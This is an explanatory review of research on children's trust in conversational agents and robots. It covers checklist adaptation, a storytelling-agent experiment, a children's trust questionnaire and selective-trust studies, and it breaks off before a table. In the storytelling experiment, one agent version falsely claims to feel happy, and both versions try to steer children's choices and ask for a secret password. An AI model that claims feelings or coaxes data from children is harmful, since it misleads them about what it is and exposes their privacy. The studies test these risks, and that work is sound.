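ALTAI has no numbered question about children. Wang and colleagues found that AI ethics guidelines in general either overlook children or treat everyone under 18 as one group, and rarely discuss how parents should decide on a child's behalf.

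Escobar-Planas, Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos (2022) began adapting the list in *Guidelines to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents for Children* by comparing it with the 2021 edition of *Guidance on AI and children*, which UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency, writes for governments and companies. They picked out the main ideas in each of UNICEF's nine requirements and judged how closely these matched the seven European requirements. Protecting children's data, for example, matched privacy strongly and human agency moderately. Preparing children for present and future developments in AI was the only UNICEF requirement with nothing but weak matches. ALTAI covers the skills people need at work but leaves out education.

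Four experts, including Escobar-Planas, then rated the 69 questions on the list. One specialised in ethical AI, one in conversational agents, one in both and one in education. Each expert gave every question four scores from 1 to 3, for how often it applies to children, how much it matters for them, how often it applies to conversational agents and how much it matters there. They worked separately at first, and 74% of their answers agreed. After they met to discuss their disagreements and revised their ratings, agreement rose to 84%.

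Escobar-Planas and colleagues treated frequency as the likelihood of a problem and importance as its impact:

`Risk = Likelihood × Impact`

`Total Risk = Child Risk × Agent Risk`

Human agency, the part of ALTAI that covers over-reliance, attachment and mistaking a machine for a person, scored highest. Its risk for children was 6.45, the average likelihood (2.15) multiplied by the average impact (3.00). For conversational agents, the risk was 8.41 (2.87 × 2.93). Multiplying the two risks gives a score of 54.24 out of a possible 81.

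| European requirement | Child risk | Agent risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy and data governance | 4.99 | 6.96 | 34.75 |
| Human agency and oversight | 5.21 | 5.87 | 30.59 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 4.14 | 5.71 | 23.63 |
| Transparency | 4.56 | 5.14 | 23.43 |
| Accountability | 3.10 | 4.93 | 15.28 |
| Technical robustness and safety | 3.38 | 4.10 | 13.85 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 2.59 | 3.00 | 7.78 |

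Privacy ranks first in this table only because the European list combines human agency with human oversight, whose total was 13.82. A developer addressing the greatest risk first would start with privacy if she compared the seven requirements, but with human agency if she compared their parts.

Four experts are enough to spot a gap in a list, because anyone can check whether the gap is there. All four said the list lacked questions on education and personal development, such as critical thinking and self-control. But a panel this small can't rank risks precisely. If one expert changes one rating by one step, the average for that question moves by 0.25, and the formula multiplies four such averages together. The difference between fairness at 23.63 and transparency at 23.43 is therefore not meaningful. The scale is also crude, since a question that never applies to children still gets a likelihood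 of 1.

Four other experts might have reached a different view, even though this panel agreed after a discussion. The panel was European and included no children or parents. Escobar-Planas and colleagues were surprised that societal well-being came last. They suggest that its questions about work lowered the score because they hardly apply to children, and that questions on education would have changed the result. A low risk score can therefore result from questions missing from the list.

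### Five guidelines

The experts' comments are more useful than their numbers to anyone building an agent. Escobar-Planas and colleagues sorted them into five guidelines:

- Involve children, parents and teachers in design and testing, in ways that children enjoy.
- Make users aware that they are dealing with AI, which has no feelings or authority but can influence them.
- Manage risks by testing with varied groups of children, protecting recordings of their voices and letting them report problems.
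- Suit the agent's behaviour to the child's age, and involve her guardians.
- Be transparent about how the agent works and what it cannot do.

Transparency supports the other four. For instance, a child who knows that an agent records her may be more careful about what she tells it.

The experts discussed a game on a conversational agent that took its material from the web and told a child to put a coin on a connected plug. One expert also advised against having an agent say things like "I am happy", because children should understand that it has no feelings.

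In *From Ethical Guidelines to Practical Guidance to Develop Trustworthy Conversational Agents*, Escobar-Planas, Gómez and Martínez-Hinarejos turned the guidelines into design measures for an agent that helps children list the toys they want. The agent should offer at least three suggestions at a time, to steer the child less, and call a guardian if the child mentions weapons or sex. They accept that the recommendations are still broad and that developers have to adapt them to each product.

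### Two versions of one agent

The storytelling agent was a fuller test of the guidelines. Three developers built it over about four months, with advice from seven experts. A child talks with it through a microphone and a speaker. It begins a story, such as one about a farmer walking in the woods, and lets the child choose whether he finds a king, a bear or a sheep. After three such choices, the story reaches one of 108 endings. The developers wrote all the endings in advance because Italy had banned ChatGPT at the time.

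The control version imitates commercial voice assistants. It has a human name, Bruno, and lines such as "I'm glad to be here with you". The child-friendly version is called Gabo, a name that children suggested. It first asks the child's age and tells her to fetch an adult she trusts, and both have to consent before the story can start. It introduces itself as a machine that is not human or alive and has no feelings or wishes, and it tells her that she can stop talking to it whenever she likes. Its vocabulary and stories depend on her age.

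Escobar Planas lists 17 measures behind the child-friendly version. The control version shares four of them: software chosen for privacy, speech recognition that can handle children's speech, three choices at a time, and logs for later audits. So even the control was designed more carefully than many commercial products.

The three developers scored both versions themselves because ALTAI requires detailed knowledge of a system. They rated each of the 69 questions as low, medium or high. Their ratings agreed 70% of the time at first and 90% after discussion. Escobar Planas averaged the ratings and converted them to percentages, apparently so that all low ratings would give 0% and all high ratings 100%.

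| European requirement | Gain in points | Control | Child-friendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 33 | 30% | 63% |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 32 | 33% | 65% |
| Human agency and oversight | 29 | 50% | 79% |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 58% | 67% |
| Accountability | 4 | 50% | 54% |
| Technical robustness and safety | 2 | 58% | 60% |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 0 | 78% | 78% |
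| All questions | 15 | 51% | 66% |

The total counts every question equally, so requirements with more questions weigh more. Weighting the seven requirements equally would make little difference here, giving 51% and 67%.

Scores rose most on the requirements that the new introduction affects most. One developer noted that small children might not understand what the control means when it calls itself an "interactive system". Robustness barely changed because the two versions run on mostly the same software. The control scored highest on societal well-being, at 78%, but the panel found this requirement incomplete for children. An agent can score well on it even if no one has considered what a child learns from the agent.

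The scores have two weaknesses as evidence. The developers knew which version they had tried to improve, and Escobar Planas acknowledges that this may have biased them. The test is also partly circular, because the guidelines came from ALTAI, and a system built to satisfy a list should score better on it. The 15-point gain does show that the guidelines led the developers to make changes that raise the ALTAI score. But ALTAI has no pass mark, so the gain doesn't show whether 66% is good enough.

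### The experiment with children

Escobar Planas recruited 50 children from schools in Italy and Spain, and technical problems left 49 to analyse. About half were 6 or 7 years old, and the rest were 10 or 11. She assigned them at random, 24 to the control and 25 to the child-friendly version.

Before the conversation, an experimenter gave each child an envelope marked "top secret" with a password inside. The child typed the password into a tablet to start the session, and the experimenter explained that nobody should ask for it again. The child then made up a story with the agent while a teacher or parent sat behind her. The adult then left, and the agent began another story in which it tried to influence the child's choices. At the end, it asked for the password. An interviewer then talked with the child for about 15 minutes.

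In the table, *p* is the probability of a difference between the two groups at least as large as the one observed if the version had no effect. Values below 0.05 conventionally count as statistically significant.

| Belief or behaviour | All children | Difference between versions | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought the agent had feelings | 50% | 75% with the control, 25% with the child-friendly version | < 0.001 |
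| Thought it was alive | 37% | 52% with the control, 23% with the child-friendly version | 0.044 |
| Thought it could decide to do something for itself | 33% | Not significant | 0.173 |
| Thought it could be a friend | 81% | Not significant | 0.130 |
| Would tell it a secret | 65% | Not significant | 0.850 |
| Thought it would keep a secret | 66% | Not significant | 0.087 |
| Gave it the password | 63% | Not significant | 0.709 |
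| Followed its suggestions more than average | 29% | Not significant | 0.938 |

### Did the children take it for a person?

The interviewers asked whether the agent was alive and had feelings, which are true of dogs as well as people. They did not ask whether it was human. Few children seem to have thought that they were talking to a person. When Escobar Planas showed them seven pictures and asked which were most like the agent, they found the computer most similar. Older children picked a picture of friends more often than younger ones (84% against 29%), but many who chose it were thinking of people taking turns in a conversation.

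The result on feelings is strong, but the result on being alive is much weaker, because it would have lost significance if one more child in the control group had said no. Escobar Planas also ran 80 tests on the children's interview answers, comparing them by version, age, sex, country and behaviour. About four of these would come out significant by chance.

Four children who used the child-friendly version said that the agent had no feelings because it had explained this to them. Two who used the control said that it did have feelings because it had told them it was happy. The experiment therefore compares an agent that denies having feelings with one that claims to have them. A third version that did neither would be needed to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of dropping the false claims. Some children may also have repeated the explanation without quite believing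 it.

The message that the agent had no wishes or decisions of its own was less successful. Escobar Planas thinks the agent's behaviour undermined this message. Both versions made suggestions during the second story, and some children took these as a sign of independent thought. One older child who used the control version thought it had been sad when its idea was rejected. Since the interviews came afterwards, the test of influence may have undone part of the explanation.

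Children followed 81% of the gentle suggestions made before a choice and 19% of the strong ones made afterwards, though they would have chosen some of the suggested options anyway. Knowing that Gabo was a machine did not make them noticeably harder to influence.

It also did not clearly stop children from seeing the agent as a possible friend. Children mostly said that the agent was fun, friendly and good to make stories with. One older child who used the child-friendly version reasoned that they could be friends because they knew each other's names and the agent knew the child's age. The developers had added the question about age as a safeguard.

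### Secrets and the password

The child-friendly version did not clearly make children less likely to give away the password. The reported *p* of 0.709 implies that 15 of 25 children told it to the child-friendly version and 15 of 23 told it to the control. With groups this small, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, but there is no good evidence of one.

The wording of the privacy warning may partly explain this. Gabo's introduction says that when it thinks something, "it can be stored in places where other people can look at it". A six-year-old has to work out that the agent's thoughts include what she tells it. Only one child mentioned the warning when the interviewer asked whether the agent would keep a secret. That child seems to have given up the password anyway, reasoning that there was nothing important in it.

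This answer also shows a problem with the test. The experimenter supplied the password, and it protected nothing of the child's own. Some children thought handing it over was part of the task. Others kept it because the experimenter had told them to, so the test measured obedience as well as caution about personal data. The children all regarded their parents' phone passwords as highly sensitive and might have guarded those better. But children may also hand over real information because a friendly voice asks for it, as several did here.

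The children's country made more difference than the version of the agent. In Italy, 83% of the children gave the password, compared with 44% in Spain. This gap may not be due to national culture, because the two groups also had different schools and interviewers, and the agent understood the Italian children less well.

One finding suggests that transparency could even backfire. Of the children who kept the password, 57% thought that the agent could decide to do something for itself, compared with 20% of those who gave it away. (Escobar Planas presents these figures as rates of disclosure, which does not fit her totals.) She attributes the difference to some children expecting a machine that only follows rules to keep their secrets. If she is right, telling children that an agent does only what people made it to do may reassure them when they should be careful. But Spanish children were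 more likely to think that the agent could decide for itself and less likely to give the password, so the link may come from another difference between the countries. Spanish interviewers also had to rephrase the question for children who did not understand it.

### Two verdicts on the same agent

The child-friendly version is more trustworthy under the requirements definition, although neither version has passed or failed. The result under the perception definition is less certain, because nobody asked the children to rate the agent's trustworthiness. The closest measure is their willingness to tell it a secret, which was about equal for the two versions.

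If the privacy warning had worked, fewer children would have trusted Gabo with a secret. Gabo would then have become less trustworthy by the perception definition because its developers had met a requirement more fully. Escobar-Planas was partly aiming for this drop in trust. C3AI's *Detailed Workshop Program*, from a 2025 workshop, describes her work as "de-trusting" AI in specific contexts by helping children understand its limits.

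The children's behaviour can also show whether a measure that appears to meet the requirements on a checklist works in practice.

| European requirement | Developers' scores | What happened with the children |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | 50% to 79% | Fewer thought the agent had feelings, but its suggestions influenced them about as much |
| Transparency | 30% to 63% | Several recalled that it had no feelings, and hardly any that other people could see their conversations |
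| Privacy and data governance | 58% to 67% | About as many gave it the password |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 33% to 65% | 41% of Italian children had to repeat themselves more than average, against 12% of Spanish children |

The fairness row is the most worrying because its score reflects the developers' efforts more than their results. The developers gave themselves credit for supporting both languages and for choosing speech recognition that worked well with children, but most of the children who had to repeat themselves more than ten times were young Italians.

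The developers also received credit for letting users ask Gabo for more information about itself. Escobar Planas found that neither children nor supervising adults looked for this information, and she recommends putting anything important in the introduction. But children stop listening if an introduction is too long, and Gabo's was already longer than the control's.

Children did respond to some of the other improvements. Of those who used the child-friendly version, 82% would have liked to make up part of the story themselves, compared with 35% of those who used the control. Escobar Planas reads this as a sign of creativity, though it could also mean they found the fixed choices limiting. Almost all were happy for the agent to call an adult, though Escobar Planas had expected the 10- and 11-year-olds to object more.

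The adults noticed different things from the children. All of those who supervised the child-friendly version thought its stories were suitable for the child, compared with 44% of those who supervised the control. But they were no more likely to think it was clear to the child that the agent wasn't human. A definition of trustworthiness based on the adults' perception instead of the children's would give more weight to the stories and less to the explanation about feelings.

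### UNICEF's current guidance

A developer who repeated the exercise today would have a longer list to compare with ALTAI. UNICEF published the third edition of its guidance in December 2025, with ten requirements:

1. Regulation, oversight and compliance
2. Safety
3. Data protection and privacy
4. Non-discrimination and fairness
5. Transparency, explainability and accountability
6. Respect for human and child rights through responsible AI practice
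7. Children's best interests, development and well-being
8. Inclusion
9. Preparing children for AI and giving them the skills they need
10. An environment that supports child-centred AI

The first requirement is newly listed as a separate item and mainly concerns governments. The ninth keeps the educational aim that ALTAI lacks and now explicitly mentions skills. UNICEF drew on a study with children and caregivers in twelve countries, so the new edition depends less on European views than the storytelling project did.

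The new edition also covers AI companions, AI-generated sexual abuse material, environmental damage and the supply chain, including child labour and harmful or illegal content in training data. Child labour in an agent's supply chain, like the homework chatbot's leak, would not change what users thought of the agent unless someone told them about it.

Adult consent, one of Gabo's main safeguards, may protect children less than it seems to. UNICEF's *Snapshot of AI Usage and Concerns Among Children and Parents* (2026) reports that the children it surveyed were over three times more likely than their parents or caregivers to use AI, and that one in ten asked it for advice about things that worried them. Wang and colleagues criticise guidelines that assume parents know more about technology than their children do. They would like parents and children to make more of these decisions together,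 whereas Gabo asks each for consent separately.

UNICEF's policy brief *When AI becomes a friend* (2026) compares six jurisdictions and reports that few countries have rules specifically for chatbots. The brief comes with recommendations for companies, which UNICEF warns against treating as a checklist for compliance with national law.

Companies are unsure whether to test AI with children at all. In UNICEF's *From principles to practice*, participants asked what safeguards such tests would need, and whether they could consult caregivers or use synthetic data instead. In the storytelling experiment, 81% of the children said the agent could be a friend, but only 40% of the supervising adults thought the child saw it as one. The two questions differed slightly, but such a large gap suggests that caregivers would be a poor substitute for children in these tests.

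## The K-AI Trust scale: measuring what children perceive

Under the perception definition, it is unclear whether the agent in the storytelling experiment was trustworthy, because nobody asked the children how far it deserved their trust. In *Do Children Trust AI, and Should They?*, Ragone, Buono and colleagues (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure this, the K-AI Trust scale, with Italian children aged 9 to 11. They treat trust as "the perceived trustworthiness of an AI system from the child's perspective". They do not hold the perception definition, because they reserve "trustworthiness" for a system's actual qualities, such as competence and fairness. But anyone who does hold it needs a way to measure what users perceive, and few such measures exist for children.

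### How researchers test a questionnaire

Questionnaires on trust combine several questions because one answer is a poor measure of an attitude. Researchers then have to show that the answers belong together. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha, which is higher when people who score high on one question also tend to score high on the others. Its standardised form depends only on the number of questions, `k`, and the average correlation between pairs of them, `r`:

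`alpha = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)`

A correlation of 0 means two answers are unrelated, and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Six questions with an average correlation of 0.20 have an alpha of 0.60. Nine questions with the same correlation have an alpha of 0.69, so a longer questionnaire can look more consistent without containing better questions. Boateng, Neilands and colleagues (2018) note in *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales* that researchers often accept an alpha of 0.70, although 0.90 is the recommended minimum.

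Researchers use factor analysis to look for hidden quantities, called factors, that would explain which answers go together. Suppose pupils who call a chatbot clever also call it accurate, and pupils who call it kind also call it friendly, but the two pairs of answers are unrelated. The analysis would show two factors, which a single average score would not separate. Each question has a loading, which shows how closely it follows a factor, and Boateng and colleagues advise keeping questions that load at 0.40 or more. Researchers use an exploratory analysis to identify the factors and then a confirmatory analysis to test them, ideally on new people.

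Neither method shows what the questions measure. Ten questions about how much a child likes her teacher could have a high alpha and load on a single factor without measuring whether she trusts a chatbot.

### Adapting an adult questionnaire

Ragone and colleagues began with six statements from an adult questionnaire on propensity to trust technology. Children found the word "machines" hard to interpret, so the researchers referred to computers and to assistants such as Alexa and Siri instead. At one primary school, 289 children rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 5. The average was 2.83 and alpha was only 0.60.

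The weakest statement was "For the most part, I distrust computers or systems like Alexa, Siri". The researchers reversed its scores so that disagreeing counted as trust, but the answers were still only weakly related to answers to the other statements. Removing the statement raised alpha to 0.64.

The statement may have failed because it is worded negatively, so a child who trusts Alexa has to disagree with it. Marsh (1986), in *Negative Item Bias in Ratings Scales for Preadolescent Children*, attributes children's errors on such items to their stage of cognitive development. Adults make these errors too. IEA's *To Mix or Not to Mix Positively and Negatively Worded Items* (2024) cites studies of children and adults that flagged between 1% and 36% of respondents for answering questions with opposite meanings too similarly.

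Alternatively, distrust may be more than a lack of trust. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) tested the most widely used adult questionnaire on trust in AI with 1,485 people and found that trust and distrust formed separate factors. *KUAI-Kids*, a questionnaire about ChatGPT for children aged 7 to 14, similarly separates enthusiasm from caution, and more cautious children tended to know more about ChatGPT. If children's trust and distrust are also separate, a child can be both trusting and wary, and a scale without the distrust statement does not measure her wariness. The rise in alpha does not show which explanation is right.

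Ragone and colleagues also asked the children whether what a voice assistant says is always true.

| Answer | Children | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes | 147 | 51% |
| No | 52 | 18% |
| Yes | 50 | 17% |
| I never thought about it | 41 | 14% |

(The answers add up to 290, one more than the reported sample.) Most of the children seem to have known that assistants can be wrong. The 50 who answered yes were overtrusting, so comparing their trust scores with the other children's would have shown whether the questionnaire detects overtrust. Ragone and colleagues do not report this comparison.

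### Mathematics with ChatGPT

Next, 85 of the children used ChatGPT-4o one at a time on a laptop in the school's entrance hall. Each spent a few minutes asking it at least two mathematics questions aloud. The questions ranged from 2 + 7 to 2345 × 569. The children then answered 11 closed questions, some adapted from the adult questionnaire and others based on guidance about children's rights. The average score was 2.72 out of 5.

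Alpha was 0.46 at first. For two of the questions, whether intelligent systems can make mistakes and whether they can harm people, a high answer suggests less trust. Reversing their scores raised alpha to 0.67, and dropping three questions raised it to 0.70. According to the numbering in the appendix, the three were whether intelligent systems

- can make mistakes;
- treat people equally, regardless of gender, age or skin colour;
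- should ask permission before using a child's personal data.

(The paper's methods section numbers some questions differently, but only the appendix's numbering fits the description of the reversed questions as negative.)

The remaining eight questions formed two factors, which Ragone and colleagues called "Reliability and Usefulness" and "Transparency and Critical Awareness". The second name is misleading, because that factor consists of two questions about whether children would feel comfortable if AI made important decisions about them, such as which school they attend or which games they play. The questions about knowing how systems work and how they use data, which do concern transparency, belong to the first factor. The second factor was also unstable, with one loading of 1.23, above the maximum of 1 that makes sense in this model.

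### The final questions

After another session with an AI system, 85 children from the school, mostly the same ones as before, answered the final version. The table shows what happened to each question between the ChatGPT study and the final scale.

| Question, in short | ChatGPT study | Loading in the final scale |
|---|---|---|
| Would you trust intelligent systems more if you knew how they used your data? | Kept | 0.73 |
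| Would you trust them more if you knew how they worked? | Kept | 0.68 |
| Are systems like Alexa or TikTok safe to use? | Kept | 0.61 |
| Can intelligent systems make mistakes? | Dropped | 0.56 |
| Would you rely on a computer to help you? | Not asked | 0.44 |
| Are systems like ChatGPT useful? | Kept | 0.41 |
| Is your personal information protected? | Kept | 0.41 |
| Would you trust a computer that you don't know how to use? | Not asked | 0.41 |
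| Should intelligent systems ask permission before using your data? | Dropped | 0.07 |
| Can they harm people? | Kept | Not included |
| Do they treat everyone equally? | Dropped | Not included |
| Would you be comfortable if they chose your school? | Kept | Not included |
| Would you be comfortable if they chose your games? | Kept | Not included |

The average score was 3.03 and alpha was 0.72, compared with 0.60 for the adult questionnaire. Most of that improvement could come from having nine questions instead of six, since nine questions as weakly related as the adult ones would have an alpha of 0.69.

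Ragone and colleagues concluded that the scale measures a single factor, but the evidence for this is weak. The confirmatory analysis missed all the thresholds that Boateng and colleagues recommend. The comparative fit index, for example, was 0.84 when it should be at least 0.95. Ragone and colleagues also used the same 85 children to find the factor and to confirm it. Boateng and colleagues recommend testing the factor on a new sample, or on the same people at a later date, and suggest ten respondents per question or 200 to 300 in all.

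A two-factor model fitted no better than a one-factor model, which Ragone and colleagues took as support for a single factor. But the degrees of freedom they report imply that they tested the one-factor model on seven questions and the two-factor model on all nine, so the results are not directly comparable.

The paper also gives two different lengths for the final scale, with nine questions in the appendix and seven elsewhere. The seven-question version leaves out the two questions most directly about privacy, which are whether personal information is protected and whether systems should ask permission.

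### Ethical requirements inside a measure of perception

The ethical questions fit the scale poorly. Ragone and colleagues dropped the fairness question, and the data protection question has one of the lower loadings. The question on permission is almost unrelated to the rest of the scale, but they kept it for ethical completeness and plan to reword it.

Rewording the question may not be enough, because it is about what systems should do rather than what they actually do. A child who trusts every chatbot and a child who trusts none could both think that a chatbot should always ask permission, and the scale would give each the maximum of 5 points towards trust.

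The two transparency questions have the highest loadings but a similar flaw, since they are about how a child's trust would change if she knew more. A child who answers "always" may trust the system very little now because she does not know how it works. A child who already trusts it completely might answer "never", because an explanation could add nothing, yet the scale would give her the lower score. Answers to the two questions probably correlate partly because the wording is almost identical. Neither question measures whether a child found ChatGPT transparent.

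Putting ethical requirements inside a scale like this raises a more general difficulty. The method assumes that a single attitude lies behind all the answers, so a question whose answers do not correlate with the others looks like a bad question. But ethical requirements need not be correlated. A chatbot can be accurate and leak data, or protect data and treat girls worse than boys. ALTAI's questions about accuracy and privacy would both matter even if the answers were completely unrelated. A researcher who wants a high alpha will remove a requirement that the others do not predict, even though such a requirement is especially worth checking.

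Reporting the ethical answers one by one would show differences that are lost in the overall score of 3.03. In the final study, the question on whether personal information is protected had the lowest average, 2.33, and the one on asking permission had the highest, 4.05. These children wanted systems to ask before using their data and doubted that it was safe. A school could use that information when choosing a chatbot.

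### Did wrong answers lower the scores?

ChatGPT sometimes answered incorrectly, depending on the noise in the hall and how the children phrased their questions. Some children were surprised, amused or confused. Ragone and colleagues recorded the audio, but they do not report how many children got a wrong answer or whether those children's scores were lower, so their results cannot show whether correctness affects the score.

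The scale might have missed an effect anyway, because most of its questions are about computers or "intelligent systems" in general. The question on safety names Alexa and TikTok, and none is about the answers the child has just heard. A child who watched ChatGPT get 2345 × 569 wrong could trust it less and still give the same answer about Alexa and TikTok.

Ragone and colleagues describe the scale as a measure of situational trust, meaning trust that comes from a particular interaction. They point out that its scores were almost unrelated to the children's general propensity to trust technology (a correlation of −0.14, not statistically significant). This could be because the scale measures something new, or because either questionnaire measures trust badly. The result is odd either way, because they adapted some of the scale's final questions from the propensity questionnaire.

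A better test is to give the questionnaire to groups whose trust ought to differ. Scharowski and colleagues did this by showing adults videos of a chatbot that either answered simple questions correctly or made absurd mistakes, such as claiming that 50 is bigger than 5,000. An earlier version of their study, *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024), reports average trust of 4.53 out of 7 for the accurate chatbot and 1.78 for the inaccurate one. These mistakes were easy for adults to spot, so subtler ones would probably have less effect. The experiment shows that trust scores can reflect accuracy when users can judge it for themselves, but few ten-year-olds can check 2345 × 569 in their heads.

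Children's scores may also depend on what they believed before they used the system. In C3AI's workshop programme, Sunhyo Oh and Ying Xu describe preliminary findings from interviews with children aged 8 to 10 before and after two weeks with Curio the Catbot, a chatbot that answers children's questions. Those who started with an overly optimistic view of AI tended to trust its answers without much thought, and sceptics were quick to dismiss them, whether or not they were accurate. Some children may not regard accuracy as essential, since *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (2026) suggests that they can judge a chatbot by whether it fulfils its purpose.

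### What a high score means

A high score can mean that the child has noticed the system works well, which is good, or that she is wrong about the system, which is bad. The score alone isn't enough to tell which is true.

Suppose two pupils use the invented homework chatbot after it has leaked their conversations, and they give identical answers to seven of the nine questions. The first has not heard about the leak. She thinks her information is very well protected (5 points) and strongly disagrees that AI can make mistakes (another 5, if the scores are reversed as in the ChatGPT study). The second knows about the leak, so she gives the protection of her information 1 point, and she agrees that AI can make mistakes (2 points after reversal). Her total is 7 points lower, which lowers her average by 0.78. This gap is larger than the standard deviation in the final study, which was 0.67.

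The pupil with the lower score is right on both points. The perception definition implies that the chatbot is less trustworthy for her than for her classmate, and that the company could have prevented this by hiding the leak more carefully.

Ragone and colleagues do not report whether they reverse-scored the question about mistakes in the final study. If they did not, agreeing that AI can make mistakes would raise a child's trust score, which would make the scores even harder to interpret.

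Middling scores are ambiguous too. On most of the questions the middle option is "I don't know", which counts as 3 points. A child who chose the middle option every time would score 3.00, almost exactly the average. Ragone and colleagues take the moderate averages to mean that children neither overtrusted nor distrusted AI and mostly took a cautious, balanced view. Some may have, but others may not have known what to think. A moderate average could also come from a mix of children who trust too much and children who trust too little. Without a measure of how good the system was, the researchers cannot rule out overtrust.

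Watching what children do can help interpret a score. *Do You Trust It... or Check It?* (2026) describes 11 sessions in which children played a game with an AI helper. Only one child accepted its suggestion, while three looked for evidence and five questioned it. Checking an answer is a more direct sign of caution than a 3 on a questionnaire, but the study is too small to show much about children in general.

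Researchers also have to decide which kind of trust to measure. The review *Child–Robot Relationship Formation* concludes that whether children trust robots more or less than they trust adults depends on how researchers measure trust. *Hurry Up, We Need to Find the Key!* separates trust in a robot's competence, such as following its advice, from social trust, such as telling it a secret. The K-AI scale has questions on relying on computers but none on confiding in them, so a child who would confide in a chatbot could get the same score as one who would only rely on it for arithmetic.

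### The case for asking children

Ragone and colleagues have good reasons to measure children's perceptions, and none of them requires defining trustworthiness by perception. Questionnaires written for adults contain abstract statements that children struggle to understand. Policies on trustworthy AI list principles such as fairness and transparency, but researchers have few tools for finding out how children experience them. Designers could also use the scores to spot early signs of distrust or anxiety and improve a product before children abandon it.

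Children can discuss ethical questions in concrete terms. Many in the study disliked the idea of systems "taking things without asking", though the researchers think a phrase like "data sharing" would have meant little to them. One child said that ChatGPT had been a comfort when a best friend ended their friendship. That experience matters for deciding how a chatbot should talk to children, and a security audit would not have uncovered it.

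A child knows best whether a chatbot comforts or frightens her. Ragone and colleagues originally planned to measure emotional comfort alongside perceived trustworthiness and transparency, but they acknowledge that their questions did not measure it reliably. None of the nine final questions is about how the child felt while using the system, though they do cover whether her name and home address are protected, which she has almost no way of knowing.

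## Experiments on which machines children trust

Unlike the K-AI questionnaire, experiments can show why children trust one machine more than another. Some researchers change one feature of a machine and see whether children treat it differently, and others have children choose between a machine and a person. The results depend on which kind of trust the experiment measures. A child may believe what a machine tells her about fish but not want it as a friend. She may also believe it and want it as a friend without wondering who else can see what she tells it.

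### A robot that gave bad advice

Escobar Planas, who developed the storytelling agent, also ran an experiment with Haru, a small tabletop robot. She recruited 84 children aged 5 to 8 from a Spanish school and analysed results from 81 of them, in 41 teams. The teams played the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Haru has no hands, so it suggested moves and the children decided whether to make them.

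The four versions of Haru differed in advice and manner. Each suggested either the best move every time or a poor one every time. Each was also either expressive, with a varied voice and lines such as "What do you think super-team?", or neutral, with a slow, low voice and plainer sentences. Each team first played without Haru's help, then took turns with it, and finally played mostly alone but could ask it for advice.

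Afterwards, the children said whether Haru had been friendly or serious, and whether it sometimes or never made mistakes.

| What the children judged | Correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Haru made mistakes | 82% | 50% |
| Whether Haru was expressive | 63% | 50% |
| Both | 57% | 25% |

The children judged Haru's advice much more accurately than its manner. Most of their errors about its manner came from calling the neutral robot friendly, as 72% of those who met it did. A robot may need very little expression to seem friendly to a child of this age.

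Escobar Planas concludes that children followed suggestions they knew were wrong. While Haru was helping, teams given good advice made 41% more moves than necessary, and teams given bad advice made 223% more. In a puzzle that takes at least seven moves, that would be about 10 moves compared with 23. Some children may have followed the bad advice only because it was Haru's turn, which would mean they relied on Haru without trusting it.

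The bad advice also led children to ask for help sooner. In the final stage, teams that had played with the bad adviser made their first request after 48 seconds on average, compared with 98 seconds for the other teams. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked. Escobar Planas suggests that the teams given bad advice were less confident of solving the puzzle. If she is right, a company that treated quick requests for help as a sign of trust could mistake a child's insecurity for confidence in its product.

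In interviews, 94% of the children said that Haru could be their friend, 81% that it could help with their homework and 49% that it knew everything. The quality of its advice did not significantly affect any of these responses. One child who had played with the bad adviser said "I do my homework with a pencil" and was not worried about wrong answers, since they could be erased.

The answers about homework did differ with Haru's manner. All the children who met the expressive robot thought it could help, compared with 79% of those who met the neutral one (*p* = 0.001). The size of the difference is uncertain, because these two figures average about 90% but the reported total is 81%. Escobar Planas also ran at least 36 tests on the interview answers, so one or two would probably be significant by chance, though rarely at this level. If the effect is real, it resembles the effect of the invented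 homework chatbot's warmer voice.

Escobar Planas also concludes that the children got better at solving the puzzle, but teams made 31% more moves than necessary at the start and 152% more at the end. The puzzles may have become harder, in which case these figures cannot show whether the children learned.

### When a mistake is obvious

Younger children do take a machine's mistakes into account in simpler experiments, which psychologists call selective trust tasks. A child watches a person or robot name familiar objects, correctly or incorrectly. The same person or robot then names objects the child has never seen, and the researchers record whether the child accepts the new names.

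*Younger, not older, children trust an inaccurate human informant* (Li and Yow, 2024) used this method with 120 Singaporean children aged 3 to 5, each of whom watched either a robot or an adult. The younger children trusted an inaccurate adult more than an inaccurate robot, but the older ones did not.

The New Daily (2023) describes an experiment at Concordia University in Montreal that tested whether children aged about 3 and 5 care more about an informant's competence or its similarity to themselves. The researchers found that preschoolers would rather learn from a competent robot than from an incompetent human.

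Stower, Kappas and Sommer (2024), in *When is it right for a robot to be wrong?*, showed 111 children aged 3 to 6 videos of a robot and a person naming objects. In some videos both were reliable, and in others only one was. According to PsyPost, the children trusted the robot over the person even when both had been reliable, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain that preference.

These experiments make mistakes unusually easy to spot and act on. A four-year-old already knows what a ball is, so she can tell when a robot misnames one, and she loses nothing by rejecting the next name it gives. The children who played with Haru were in a harder position because they had no better adviser in the room. A student who uses a chatbot for history homework is in an even harder one because she is asking about things she doesn't know. She could overtrust its history answers for years and still be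 good at noticing unreliable machines when she can check them.

### A parent or ChatGPT

In a study that appeared in September 2026, Kim Astor, Gustaf Gredebäck and colleagues offered 70 children in a Swedish university city their own mother or father as a better alternative to the machine. SmarterArticles' *Mum or the Machine* (2026) describes the experiment in detail. Half the children were six and half were eight. The researchers first told ChatGPT's voice mode each child's name and interests. The child then chatted with it for about five minutes and saw a short demonstration of what it could do.

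For each of 21 questions, the children then chose to ask either ChatGPT on an iPad or a parent waiting in a nearby room with a phone, and only the source they chose would answer. Seven questions were factual, such as how far away the moon is. Seven were about the child's own life, such as their first word. The other seven were about interpreting people, such as why someone might keep looking at you without speaking.

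Scores for each type of question ranged from −7, for a child who always chose the parent, to 7, for one who always chose ChatGPT. The table also shows the average scores converted into choices.

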